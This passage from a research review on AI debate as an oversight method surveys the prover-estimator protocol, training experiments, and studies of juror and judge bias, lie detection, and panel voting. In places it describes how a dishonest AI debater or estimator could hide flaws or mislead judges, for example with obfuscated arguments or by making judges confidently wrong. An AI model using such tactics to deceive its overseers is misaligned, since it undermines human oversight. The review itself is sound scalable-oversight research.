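In the 100-step argument, the estimator can say that exactly one step is false and that each step has a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks a step and calls 99 per cent too low, it gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Its expected gain is

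0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

A prover therefore gains nothing by hiding a flaw it cannot locate. If it can locate the flaw, it could gain 0.99 by picking the false step and claiming that 99 per cent is too high, but this would show the judge the flaw.

Real debates would have to divide the 100 steps in stages. In the proof, the computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each stage. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

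### Why the argument must be stable

A dishonest estimator could use the same tactic to attack a sound argument. It could claim that one of 100 true steps is false and again give each step a 99 per cent chance of being true. The honest prover knows that every step is true but can gain only 0.01 by saying so, even though the estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of changing. For an argument with 100 essential steps, *ρ* is 100, because a 1 per cent error rate in each step changes the conclusion every time if the errors never coincide.

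Their example of a more stable argument is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. Removing the majority means overturning a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Each favourable study would need a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 4.

An honest prover that can answer all the smaller claims in a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/*ρᵈ*⁺¹, where *d* is the number of rounds after the opening. With three such rounds, this minimum is 1/256 when *ρ* is 4 and one in 100 million when *ρ* is 100. A prover that often gives wrong answers can expect less against a good estimator, but training can use the difference only if it is large enough to detect.

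If the only available argument is unstable, the judge misses a true answer but does not accept a false one. Mathematical proofs have this problem because one bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Their guarantee concerns average rewards over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one.

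An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, which the 2026 version corrects. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that introduced the protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. No one knows yet how many important questions have stable arguments that an AI system could find.

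### A first attempt at training

The theorem describes how well-trained systems would behave, but training may not produce such systems. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried the protocol on reading-comprehension questions about long passages. They used small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters as both prover and estimator, and more capable models to check the final claims. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, so that the estimator could keep adapting to the prover, as the theory requires.

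The estimator was trained to lower its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). Always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25. The estimator's scores fluctuated without steady improvement, and in the main experiment its accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed during training. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50 per cent even though it could read the passage.

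Guan and Hou describe this as a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach. They argue that larger models alone would not fix it, but their experiment cannot establish that because the models were far weaker than current ones and the debates were short. The largest model needed four days for 120 rounds of training. The abstract refers to agents exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, but the measurements mostly show that the prover had learned very little.

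The experiment did not include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws either, so it doesn't show whether the protocol can defeat them. Guan and Hou recommend making the final checks reliable first, then training the estimator on coherent claims before it faces a prover that is also learning. They would test it on long arguments with a deliberately hidden mistake only once that works.

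## Prior beliefs, and whether instructions or training correct them

A debate judge who cannot check a claim has to assess how plausible it is, which depends on what the judge already believes. Jurors also arrive with ideas about how robbers behave and what self-defence looks like, and they use these ideas to make sense of the testimony.

### How jurors turn evidence into a story

Trial evidence is hard to follow. Witnesses describe events out of order and leave gaps, and the meaning of one statement often depends on several others. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, propose that jurors cope with this by building a story. Their story model has three stages:

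1. The juror works out a story that explains the evidence, using general knowledge about why people act as they do to fill the gaps.
2. The juror learns from the trial judge what each possible verdict requires.
3. The juror chooses the verdict that best matches the story. If none matches well enough, the juror should presume innocence and acquit.

A juror may think of several stories, but usually accepts the most coherent one, meaning the one that seems most complete, consistent and plausible.

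In earlier interviews, Pennington and Hastie had found that jurors who chose different verdicts told different stories about the same evidence. In a memory test, people tended to "recognise" sentences that fitted the story behind their verdict, including some they had never heard. Both results could arise if jurors decide first and then invent a story to justify the decision. To find out whether stories cause verdicts, Pennington and Hastie varied how easy each side's story was to construct.

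In one experiment, 130 students heard a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 statements for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. Each side's statements came either in the order the events had happened (story order) or in the order witnesses had given them at the trial (witness order). The table shows the percentage of students who chose a guilty verdict.

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
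|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59 | 78 |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31 | 63 |

All the students heard the same 100 statements, yet the conviction rate ranged from 31 to 78 per cent depending on the order each side used. When both sides used the same kind of order, the choice of order made little difference. Two equally skilled debaters might therefore cancel out each other's advantage in storytelling. This would not help if the wrong answer makes a better story, for example because it gives a character one clear motive when the truth involves a coincidence.

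Under Pennington and Hastie's model, a second coherent story should make jurors less certain, but the students who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdicts than the other students.

Hastie and Pennington conclude in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* that jurors give too much weight to whether a story is consistent and plausible, and too little to the credibility of its sources and the strength of each inference. Jurors also interpret the law through stories. When an instruction on self-defence said that the defendant must "exhaust all means to avoid combat", jurors often imagined what he should have done and decided that he should never have been at the scene, so they denied him a defence that the law allowed.

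Hastie and Pennington studied mostly ordinary criminal trials and say that only further research can show where else their story model applies. A debate about physics doesn't tell a story, but its judge may still look for a coherent causal explanation, and may accept a false one because it agrees with everyday experience.

### Publicity before a trial

News coverage gives jurors part of a story before they hear any evidence. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt* combined 98 results and found that people thought a defendant more likely to be guilty after unfavourable publicity and less likely after favourable publicity. The size of the effect depended on the type of crime, what the comparison group had read, and other features of the experiments.

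Publicity also changes how jurors understand the trial itself. Ruva, Guenther and Yarbrough, in *Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*, had mock jurors read news articles for or against a defendant, or unrelated articles, a week before they watched a recorded murder trial. Both kinds of publicity affected verdicts, how credible the defendant seemed, and predecisional distortion, which means interpreting new evidence in favour of the side one already prefers. In a related experiment summarised by Palo Alto University, jurors' interpretation of the evidence and their view of the defendant's credibility helped explain why publicity changed their ratings of guilt.

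Distortion is different from having a prior opinion. Suppose a judge thinks answer A is 70 per cent likely to be right, then sees evidence that is three times as likely if answer B is right. The odds on A should fall from 7:3 to 7:9, a probability of about 44 per cent. But if the judge's preference for A makes the evidence seem only 1.5 times as likely if B is right, the odds fall to 14:9, and the judge still thinks A is about 61 per cent likely. The prior opinion has affected the result twice, as the starting point and in the reading of the evidence.

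Courts often rely on jurors to put pretrial publicity out of their minds. According to *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions* (2024), many jurors think they can do this and many trial judges think they can help, but both are usually wrong. Instructions to decide only on the facts heard in court likewise have limited effect, according to Temple Law's *Your Bias Is Rubbing Off on Me* (2019). But communication researcher Jon Bruschke says in Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity* that claims of a strong publicity effect are massively overstated.

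A debate judge has less reason than a juror to ignore outside knowledge. Courts exclude news reports partly because the defendant cannot challenge them. But a debate judge who remembers that Concorde carried passengers should use that fact. The aim is to stop the judge's false beliefs from distorting the arguments without discarding the judge's true beliefs.

### Debates about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate can correct judges' prior beliefs on a subject where people hold strong views. The judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 who doubted the scientific consensus. They assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

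Each judge recorded an answer, then spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The AI systems could cite reference sources, and the judge could ask questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
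| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Doubters | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points among both mainstream judges and doubters. They say that debate helped mainstream judges most, because its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for them and 4.7 for doubters, which was not statistically significant. The advantages differ mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and doubters more accurate.

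The consultancy results suggest why. When the consultant argued against a judge's first answer, mainstream judges gave up 78 per cent of their wrong answers and 61 per cent of their right ones, while doubters gave up 72 per cent of their wrong answers but only 39 per cent of their right ones. Doubters were apparently better at resisting bad advice, though each percentage is based on between 40 and 76 consultancies. A test of whether judges' beliefs changed the effect of debate relative to consultancy was also inconclusive (*p* = .13).

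The two groups began with almost the same accuracy, so people's general views on COVID-19 were only weakly related to which specific claims they got wrong. This makes the experiment a weaker test of overcoming false beliefs than its subject suggests. In the science debates run by Carro and colleagues, however, judges with a false general belief started with much lower accuracy than the others.

Judges' initial confidence may matter more. After a debate, 62 per cent of judges who began with a wrong answer and low confidence switched to the right one, compared with 50 per cent of those with moderate confidence and 33 per cent of those with high confidence. After a consultancy, 42 per cent of the highly confident judges who began with a wrong answer switched, but the difference from debate was not significant. Highly confident judges abandoned fewer of their right answers after a debate (13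 per cent) than after a consultancy (27 per cent).

Judges' final confidence was also more accurate after debate, with an average Brier score of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancy. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. Judges did only slightly better than that baseline after debate, and considerably worse than it after consultancy.

### When the judge expects the AI to be right

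People who use AI systems usually have a different prior belief, that the system probably knows the answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias* by truthfully telling participants that the AI was usually, but not always, right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

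After talking to the model, participants were right 71 per cent of the time, significantly less often than the model, at 75 per cent. Those who had read both arguments scored 73 per cent and the others 69 per cent, but the first group did not improve significantly more than the second. In an exploratory analysis, however, those who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

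These results are compatible because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. If the arguments had raised accuracy by 16 points on those questions and changed nothing on the rest, overall accuracy would have risen by only 4 points. The 16-point gain would still be a large benefit to someone trying to catch an AI system's mistakes.

Some participants overcame the model's mistakes by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues reviewed 72 conversations in which the participant gave the right answer although the model was initially wrong. In 20 of them, the model simply switched to the right answer. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, combined the model's replies to work out the answer, or did both. A model that was wrong but consistent would be harder to catch this way.

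The second study gave people more time and better resources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75 per cent of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of research questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not help, as people with it were right 73 per cent of the time and people without it 74 per cent. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggested questions were likely to be useful.

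Researching a question made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. The same was true of a second batch of participants, who earned an extra $15 for most of the questions they got right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. A participant might verify several true statements in the AI's explanation and become surer of its false conclusion. But online sources may also have been misleading on the questions the AI got wrong. Ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer were right 73 per cent of the time, so seeing the answer did not obviously make people less accurate.

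These findings are less encouraging than those of an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, in which people with an AI assistant outperformed both the assistant and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that people who answered factual questions correctly had sent the assistant fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6). The difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment, but there was no difference for reading-comprehension questions.

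Harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations. But the pattern also fits a simple strategy in which people answer when they know the answer and otherwise trust the AI. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers, and the AI is right on a share *m* of the rest, this strategy has an accuracy of

*k* + (1 − *k*)*m*

Suppose a person knows 40 per cent of the answers and trusts an AI on the rest. If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the others, the person will score 82 per cent. The pair does better than either alone, although nobody has evaluated an argument. The advantage disappears once the AI knows everything the person knows, which is the situation debate is meant for.

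Debate is also less useful if the judge knows or can guess which answer the AI system would have given by itself. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect. For example, a judge deciding whether a new model is safe will probably know that the model's own answer is yes. Hiding that answer helps only when the judge cannot infer it from the question.

### Training people to detect lies

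*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies comparing trained and untrained people. Training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. In the 11 studies that measured accuracy on lies and truths separately, it improved the detection of lies by 0.42 standard deviations and of truths by only 0.06. Trainees seem to have become somewhat better at telling lies from truths, because if training had only made them more suspicious, they should have become worse at recognising truths.

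The improvement is small in practical terms. If each person judges 16 messages and is right about half the time, chance alone gives their accuracy scores a standard deviation of about 12.5 percentage points. People differ very little in real ability, so a gain of 0.33 standard deviations is about 4 points, which would raise accuracy from 54 to 58 per cent.

Training worked best when it taught people to pay attention to what speakers said. Training on body language or tone of voice had only small effects, as did telling people whether their judgements were right. One commercial approach teaches people to spot micro-expressions, very brief facial movements that supposedly reveal hidden emotions. When Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues tested it in *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, the trained group did not do better.

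People can learn cues to deception without getting better at detecting lies. In *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training*, older adults became better at recognising the facial and verbal cues they had studied but no better at detecting lies. Bogaard and colleagues found that people with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues were modestly better at recognising truths, but not lies.

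The most relevant result for a debate judge is the advantage of training on content. Even this may not carry over, because the content cues in these studies come from people describing their own experiences. A debate judge would need to learn different skills, such as noticing when a quotation does not support the conclusion drawn from it.

### Instructions to jurors

Courts more often try to correct jurors by telling them what to watch for. Since the 1970s, American trial judges have used the *Telfaire* instruction to remind jurors to consider, for example, whether an eyewitness had a good opportunity to see the offender. In 2012, New Jersey introduced the much more detailed *Henderson* instructions, named after the case that led to them. They explain how memory works, warn that a confident witness may be wrong, and describe how police can influence a line-up.

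Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, showed 335 people a video of a murder trial that depended on one eyewitness. In the version with strong identification evidence, the officer running the photographic line-up did not know who the suspect was and showed the witness eight photographs. In the weak version, the officer knew who the suspect was, showed five photographs, and told the witness afterwards that she had made the right choice. The New Jersey instructions discuss these differences, so jurors who applied the instructions should have trusted the weak identification less.

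The table shows the results alongside those of two earlier experiments that Papailiou and colleagues describe. Greene tested the *Telfaire* instruction. Pawlenko and colleagues gave 293 students either a 24-slide lesson on how to evaluate eyewitnesses or one of two standard instructions. The figures are the percentages of mock jurors who voted guilty. In the last two rows, mock jurors without the safeguard received standard instructions.

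| Safeguard | Strong identification, without safeguard | Weak identification, without safeguard | Strong identification, with safeguard | Weak identification, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Telfaire* instruction | 41 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| New Jersey instructions | 26 | 23 | 12 | 9 |
| Slide lesson | about 30 | about 30 | 55 | 16 |

The New Jersey instructions made people more sceptical but no better at telling strong identifications from weak ones, since convictions fell by 14 points in both cases. The *Telfaire* instruction did more harm. Greene's mock jurors had already noticed that the weak identification was weak, and the instruction made them distrust the strong one almost as much. Only the slide lesson widened the gap between how people treated strong and weak identifications.

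The New Jersey experiment does not rule out a modest benefit. The gap between strong and weak identifications was 3 points with both the standard and the new instructions, but the margin of error on the change is about 16 points either way. A second test, *Henderson Instructions*, makes a large benefit less likely. Among 468 adults, the instructions again made jurors more sceptical in general instead of more sensitive to unreliable witnesses.

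More precise advice may not help. Helm and Chen (2025), in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, asked people to judge real identifications by witnesses who had watched a staged laptop theft. Some participants read a general warning, and others learned how often witnesses are right at different levels of confidence, from about 65 per cent at low confidence to 95 per cent at high confidence. Helm and Chen found no evidence that either instruction helped.

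They point out that the instructions that sensitised people in experiments all taught or trained them, rather than only warning or informing them. This fits the slide lesson, but it does not show which part of the lesson worked. The students also read a short written case instead of watching a trial. A court would have to decide who should deliver the lesson.

Courts have also begun to warn jurors about demeanour. In *Taniwha v R* (2016), the New Zealand Supreme Court said that trial judges should caution jurors about relying on a witness's demeanour when deciding whether to believe them. Such a warning might prevent a jury from rejecting an honest witness for seeming nervous. But people detect lies about as well from a transcript as from a video, so even jurors who obeyed the warning would probably still be poor at detecting lies unless they also had a better way to assess the testimony.

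### Keeping misleading arguments from the judge

If people cannot ignore something once they have heard it, it may be better to keep it from them. Courts do this through the law of evidence. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, relevant evidence is generally admissible, and evidence is relevant if it makes an important fact even slightly more or less probable. But Rule 403 lets a trial judge exclude such evidence if the danger of misleading or prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof.

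A numerical example shows the reasoning behind this rule. Suppose a kind of argument is 1.2 times as likely to appear on the right side of a debate as on the wrong side. A judge who starts at 50 per cent should move to about 55 per cent on hearing it. If the argument is so vivid that the judge moves to 75 per cent instead, the judge's estimate would have been more accurate without it.

Developers could apply this idea to AI debate by training debaters to avoid certain kinds of argument, or by having a mediator remove those arguments before the judge reads the debate. Legal rules are an attractive starting point because courts have long experience with disputes in which both sides have a lot to lose.

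Some of these rules serve purposes other than finding the truth, but they are fairly easy to recognise, and debate designers could leave them out. Lawyer–client privilege, for example, keeps useful evidence out of court so that people can speak freely to their lawyers, and similar rules protect marriages. Other parts of the legal system put finality or protection of the innocent ahead of accuracy.

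The people who wrote the rules may also have been wrong about what misleads jurors. Courts have encouraged jurors to rely on demeanour and on eyewitnesses' confidence at trial, but psychologists have found both to be poor guides. A rule's long use in court is therefore a reason to test it in debate, but not enough reason to adopt it.

Someone also has to apply the rules. In Kovera's survey, trial judges were as willing to admit a flawed study as a sound one. A human mediator in a technical debate might do no better, and an AI mediator that could recognise misleading arguments could decide the debate by choosing what to remove. Rules that depend on the form of an argument are safer because simple software can enforce them. Marking unverified quotations is already close to such a rule. Other such rules might bar debaters from mentioning the judge's political views, vouching for their own honesty,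 or introducing new evidence in a final speech that the opponent cannot answer.

### Choosing and preparing debate judges

The results from Rahman and colleagues give little reason to choose judges by their general beliefs, since debate improved both groups equally. Asking judges for an answer and a confidence rating before each debate would be more useful. Those who are very sure could then leave the question to someone else, because they are the least likely to correct a mistake. This would remove some well-informed judges, so it makes most sense on subjects where confident people are often wrong.

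Developers can give an AI judge different beliefs by assigning it a persona. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the background and COVID-19 views of their human judges, which raised its accuracy in debates from 69.8 to 77.3 per cent, or to 78.5 per cent when the debaters knew the persona. But the model agreed with the people it was imitating in only 66 per cent of debates, compared with 68 per cent without a persona, so the personas did not make its decisions more like theirs. An argument that fails to fool an AI judge with a persona may therefore still fool the person it imitates.

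The research on instructions suggests giving judges specific tasks instead of general warnings. Telling a judge to beware of persuasive arguments could easily make both debaters seem less credible. A debate protocol could instead require the judge to write down which quotation supports each answer, and what else that quotation could mean, before choosing an answer. This resembles the successful lesson more than the unsuccessful warnings, though researchers would still have to test it in debates.

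Practice debates with known answers would let judges learn from their mistakes. In some of these debates, the right answer should sound implausible or its defender should argue badly, since otherwise judges could do well by trusting their first impression. Khan and colleagues trained their judges, but they also selected the best ones and let debaters use verified quotations, so their results do not show how much the training helped.

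Researchers could test such training as they test for sensitisation, by checking whether it widens the gap between how often judges accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Detecting this takes a surprisingly large experiment. With *n* independent decisions in each of the four groups (trained and untrained judges, right and wrong answers), and acceptance rates near 50 per cent, the standard error of the change in the gap is

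√(4 × 0.25/*n*) = 1/√*n*

For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point change, the change must be about 2.8 standard errors, so *n* must be (2.8/0.1)², or 784. The whole experiment would need about 3,100 decisions, more than three times as many as Khan and colleagues collected from people in their final test.

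## Whether several judges do better than one

Training one judge to be reliable is slow, so a developer might instead ask several judges and accept the majority's answer. Courts do something similar with juries. The mathematical case for majority voting dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet worked out the conditions under which a majority vote is more likely to be right than a single voter.

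Condorcet's jury theorem requires that each voter be right more than half the time and that the votes be independent, so that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these conditions, a majority is more accurate than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, point out that if votes are independent but each voter is right less than half the time, the majority is less accurate than a single voter.

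For an odd number of voters *n*, each right with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is right is

P(majority correct) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *pᵏ*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *n*. The average person in lie-detection experiments meets the accuracy condition for truths (61 per cent) but not for lies (47 per cent). The table shows how often a majority of such people would be right if they voted independently.

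| Voters | Truths | Lies | Overall, if half are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 47 | 54 |
| 11 | 78 | 42 | 60 |
| 101 | 99 | 27 | 63 |

Voting improves overall accuracy but strengthens truth bias. One person calls 57 per cent of the messages true, while a majority of eleven calls 68 per cent true. The votes contain useful information, since lies attract an average of 5.2 suspicious votes out of eleven and truths only 4.3, but majority rule requires six suspicious votes to call a message a lie, which is too many. If five were enough, the group would recognise 65 per cent of lies and 56 per cent of truths.

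Truth bias is less of a problem in a debate between two answers, but the judges still need to be right more than half the time and to make different mistakes.

### When judges make the same mistakes

People who watch the same speaker do not judge independently. If an honest speaker looks shifty, most of the eleven voters will probably notice, and many will make the same mistake. Similarly, the judges of a debate all read the same speeches, so a misleading argument may fool most of them.

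Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two judges' errors. Averaging the impressions of *n* judges is then only as good as averaging those of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. However many judges there are, this number never exceeds 1/*ρ*. With a correlation of .5, even a thousand judges are worth less than two independent ones. If one judge is right with probability Φ(*z*), using the same signal detection model as before, the panel's average impression is right with probability

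Φ(*z*√(*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)))

For judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, this gives the following percentages.

| Correlation between errors | 1 judge | 11 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 80 | 99 |
| .2 | 60 | 69 | 71 |
| .5 | 60 | 63 | 64 |

Judges can make the same mistakes without ever talking to each other, because some questions mislead most people. Burdea and Woon's experiment shows how much this matters. In it, 250 students judged whether statements about politics and general knowledge were true, in groups of five that decided by majority vote. Some groups could chat by text message for up to three minutes before voting. The researchers classed statements as easy or hard by how many students were right about them at the start. The table shows the percentage of votes and group decisions that were correct.

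| | Easy statements | Hard statements |
|---|---|---|
| Individual votes, no chat | 77 | 33 |
| Group decisions, no chat | 92 | 22 |
| Individual votes after chat | 81 | 44 |
| Group decisions after chat | 83 | 44 |

Condorcet's formula predicts these results almost exactly without taking the chat into account, giving 92 per cent for the easy statements and 20 per cent for the hard ones. Voting made groups more accurate than individuals on statements that most individuals judged correctly, and less accurate on those that most got wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out overall, with individual votes right 52 per cent of the time and group decisions 53 per cent.

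The chat made individual votes more accurate on both easy and hard statements, but it also made members of a group vote alike. On easy statements, a majority of five independent voters who are each right 81 per cent of the time would be right 95 per cent of the time, while the groups that chatted were right 83 per cent of the time. Voting alike did less harm on hard statements, because a majority of independent voters would have been wrong even more often than the groups that chatted. Overall, groups that chatted were right 60 per cent of the time.

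Debate is meant for hard questions, on which a judge's first impression may well be wrong. A developer can't tell from the vote whether the majority is wrong, since judges could split nine to two either because the nine are right or because the same argument misled them all.

### Groups that try to detect lies

People who discuss a message before judging it often detect lies slightly better than people who judge alone. *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, by Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, reviews the earlier experiments. In one, published in 2004, Frank and colleagues asked students to judge ten people who gave true or false opinions on the death penalty or smoking in public. Groups of six recognised more lies than individuals did, but no more truths. Groups could declare themselves hung, and those that did more often were more accurate, probably because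 they avoided deciding about the hardest speakers.

Klein and Epley (2015) tested whether the benefit comes from discussion or just from having more people. They ran four experiments with between 180 and 360 participants each, according to Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying*. In the first, groups of three recognised 63.9 per cent of lies and individuals 51.2 per cent. Combining the answers of three people who had judged separately gave an accuracy of only 54 per cent, as Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village* reports. Under Condorcet's theorem, a majority of three independent people who are each right 54 per cent of the time is right only 56 per cent of the time, so combining separate answers should add little. The discussion must therefore have added something that the separate answers did not contain.

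The groups' advantage was smaller when more was at stake. Klein and Epley showed people clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which contestants promise to share a jackpot and may then try to steal it. Groups were right 53.2 per cent of the time and individuals 48.7 per cent, according to Medical Xpress's *New study finds group discussion improves lie detection* (2015). Epley cautions in Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport* that the effects of group work are small and variable. ScienceAlert describes an unpublished follow-up in which discussion made individuals more accurate even though their group did not have to agree on an answer.

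Other researchers have had mixed results. Hamlin and colleagues cite an experiment by McHaney and colleagues in which established groups did better than individuals, and one by Culhane and colleagues in which pairs did not. Park and colleagues found no advantage for groups of three to six, though their participants judged only two speakers.

Hamlin and colleagues' own experiment is closer to a panel of debate judges, because participants worked from written statements and never met. Participants judged 16 accounts of holidays, half of them invented, and gave their reasons. They then read the judgments and reasons of 1, 5, 9 or 13 earlier participants and could change their minds. A control group read a short summary of the account instead. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments.

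| What participants read | First judgment | Second judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 61.1 | 58.4 |
| 1 other opinion | 65.3 | 66.3 |
| 5 other opinions | 65.4 | 68.1 |
| 9 other opinions | 67.8 | 70.9 |
| 13 other opinions | 63.6 | 67.9 |

Accuracy improved significantly across the four groups that read other opinions, but the number of opinions made no significant difference. The only direct comparison with the control group narrowly missed significance (*p* = .051).

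Participants also seem to have made poor use of the number of opinions on each side. Hamlin and colleagues had chosen accounts that about 60 per cent of people judged correctly. If 60 per cent of the earlier participants were right about each account, the majority view among 13 of them would be right about 77 per cent of the time. Someone who ignored the reasons and sided with the majority would therefore have done better than the people who read them. The share of opinions that contradicted a participant's first judgment did not predict whether the participant changed it.

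Discussion may also make groups more suspicious without making them much better at telling true from false. In *Thinking together* (Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante, 2026), 111 students rated two real and two fake news stories on a six-point scale, before and after discussing them in threes or writing down their own thoughts. Ratings of fake stories became significantly more accurate after discussion, by half a point, but not after solitary reflection. Over both activities combined, ratings of real stories became slightly, but not significantly, less accurate. One of the real stories was a newspaper article claiming that reusing surgical masks does more harm than wearing none, so doubting it was not obviously a mistake.

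Discussion has a clearer advantage over voting when someone can prove the answer. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* describes research on group problem-solving in which one person with a conclusive argument can win over a mistaken majority, an effect psychologists call "truth wins". The strength of the argument matters more than the person's confidence. This suggests discussion should help a panel most in debates with verified quotations, where one member may notice a line the others missed. It should help less when members have only an impression of which debater sounds more believable.

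### How accurate real juries are

Researchers can't score the accuracy of real juries as they would in an experiment, because they rarely have independent proof of who was guilty. Instead, they ask trial judges how they would have decided the same cases. In the best-known comparison, Kalven and Zeisel found that trial judges agreed with juries in a little over three-quarters of American criminal trials. PoliSciData's *Do Judges and Juries See Cases Differently* brings together Kalven and Zeisel's results and those of two later studies, by Eisenberg and colleagues and by Hannaford-Agor and colleagues. Trial judges tend to be more severe than juries.

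How often two judges agree limits how accurate they can be on average. Suppose a trial judge and jury agree in 78 of every 100 trials. In each of the other 22, exactly one of them is wrong. Even if both are right whenever they agree, their average accuracy is only 89 per cent.

Going further requires an assumption about how often both are wrong. If the trial judge and jury are equally accurate, with probability *a*, and make mistakes independently, they agree with probability

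*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

If two decision-makers are equally accurate and err independently, agreement in 78 per cent of trials implies that each is right about 87 per cent of the time. But they hear the same witnesses, and a confident eyewitness who has picked the wrong man may convince both. If both were wrong in 10 trials out of 100, and each was wrong in half of the 22 trials where they disagreed, each would be right only 79 per cent of the time, with the same rate of agreement.

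Two people can agree often without considering the evidence. If each convicts 80 per cent of defendants at random, they will agree in 68 per cent of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). A verdict can also be legally correct but factually wrong, as when a jury acquits a guilty man because the prosecution has not proved its case.

The same problem arises with panels of AI judges. Models with the same weakness will agree when they are wrong, which can mislead a developer who has no answer key and takes agreement between two models as a sign that both are right.

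### Panels of people in AI debates

Carro and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on panels in AI debate. They also tested several ways of combining judges in their science debates, and human judges did best when they voted. Majorities were right 43.1 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 62.5 per cent after. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Both increases were statistically significant.

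Carro and colleagues calculated these percentages afterwards by combining answers from people who had judged debates in other parts of the study, so nobody voted as a group. Of the 72 groups formed this way, 45 were right by simple majority and 47 with confidence weighting, a difference too small to show that weighting helps. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the weighted result runs from about 54 to 76 per cent.

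About 61 per cent of the individuals whose answers Carro and colleagues pooled were right after the debate, so pooling improved accuracy by between 2 and 4 points. Pooled accuracy rose by nearly 20 points from before the debate to after it, while individual accuracy rose by about 13. The larger rise includes the effect of the debate itself, which majority voting exaggerates, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. Slightly fewer than half of the individuals were right before the debate, and a majority vote makes such a group wrong more often. Most were right afterwards, so the vote raised accuracy.

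There is nevertheless a good reason to expect confidence weighting to help. In these debates, 74 per cent of judgments were right when the judge reported at least 75 out of 100 confidence, compared with 61 per cent of all judgments. For independent voters whose accuracy is known, the best weight for each vote is

*w* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the voter's chance of being right. A voter who is right 75 per cent of the time gets a weight of 1.10, and one who is right 55 per cent of the time gets 0.20, so the first should outweigh five of the second. Reported confidence is only a substitute for *p*, and a poor one in ordinary lie detection. A debater that makes judges both wrong and sure would also gain from the weighting. UK AISI lists confidence weighting among its open questions for human supervision, along with whether raters should pool their answers or discuss them first.

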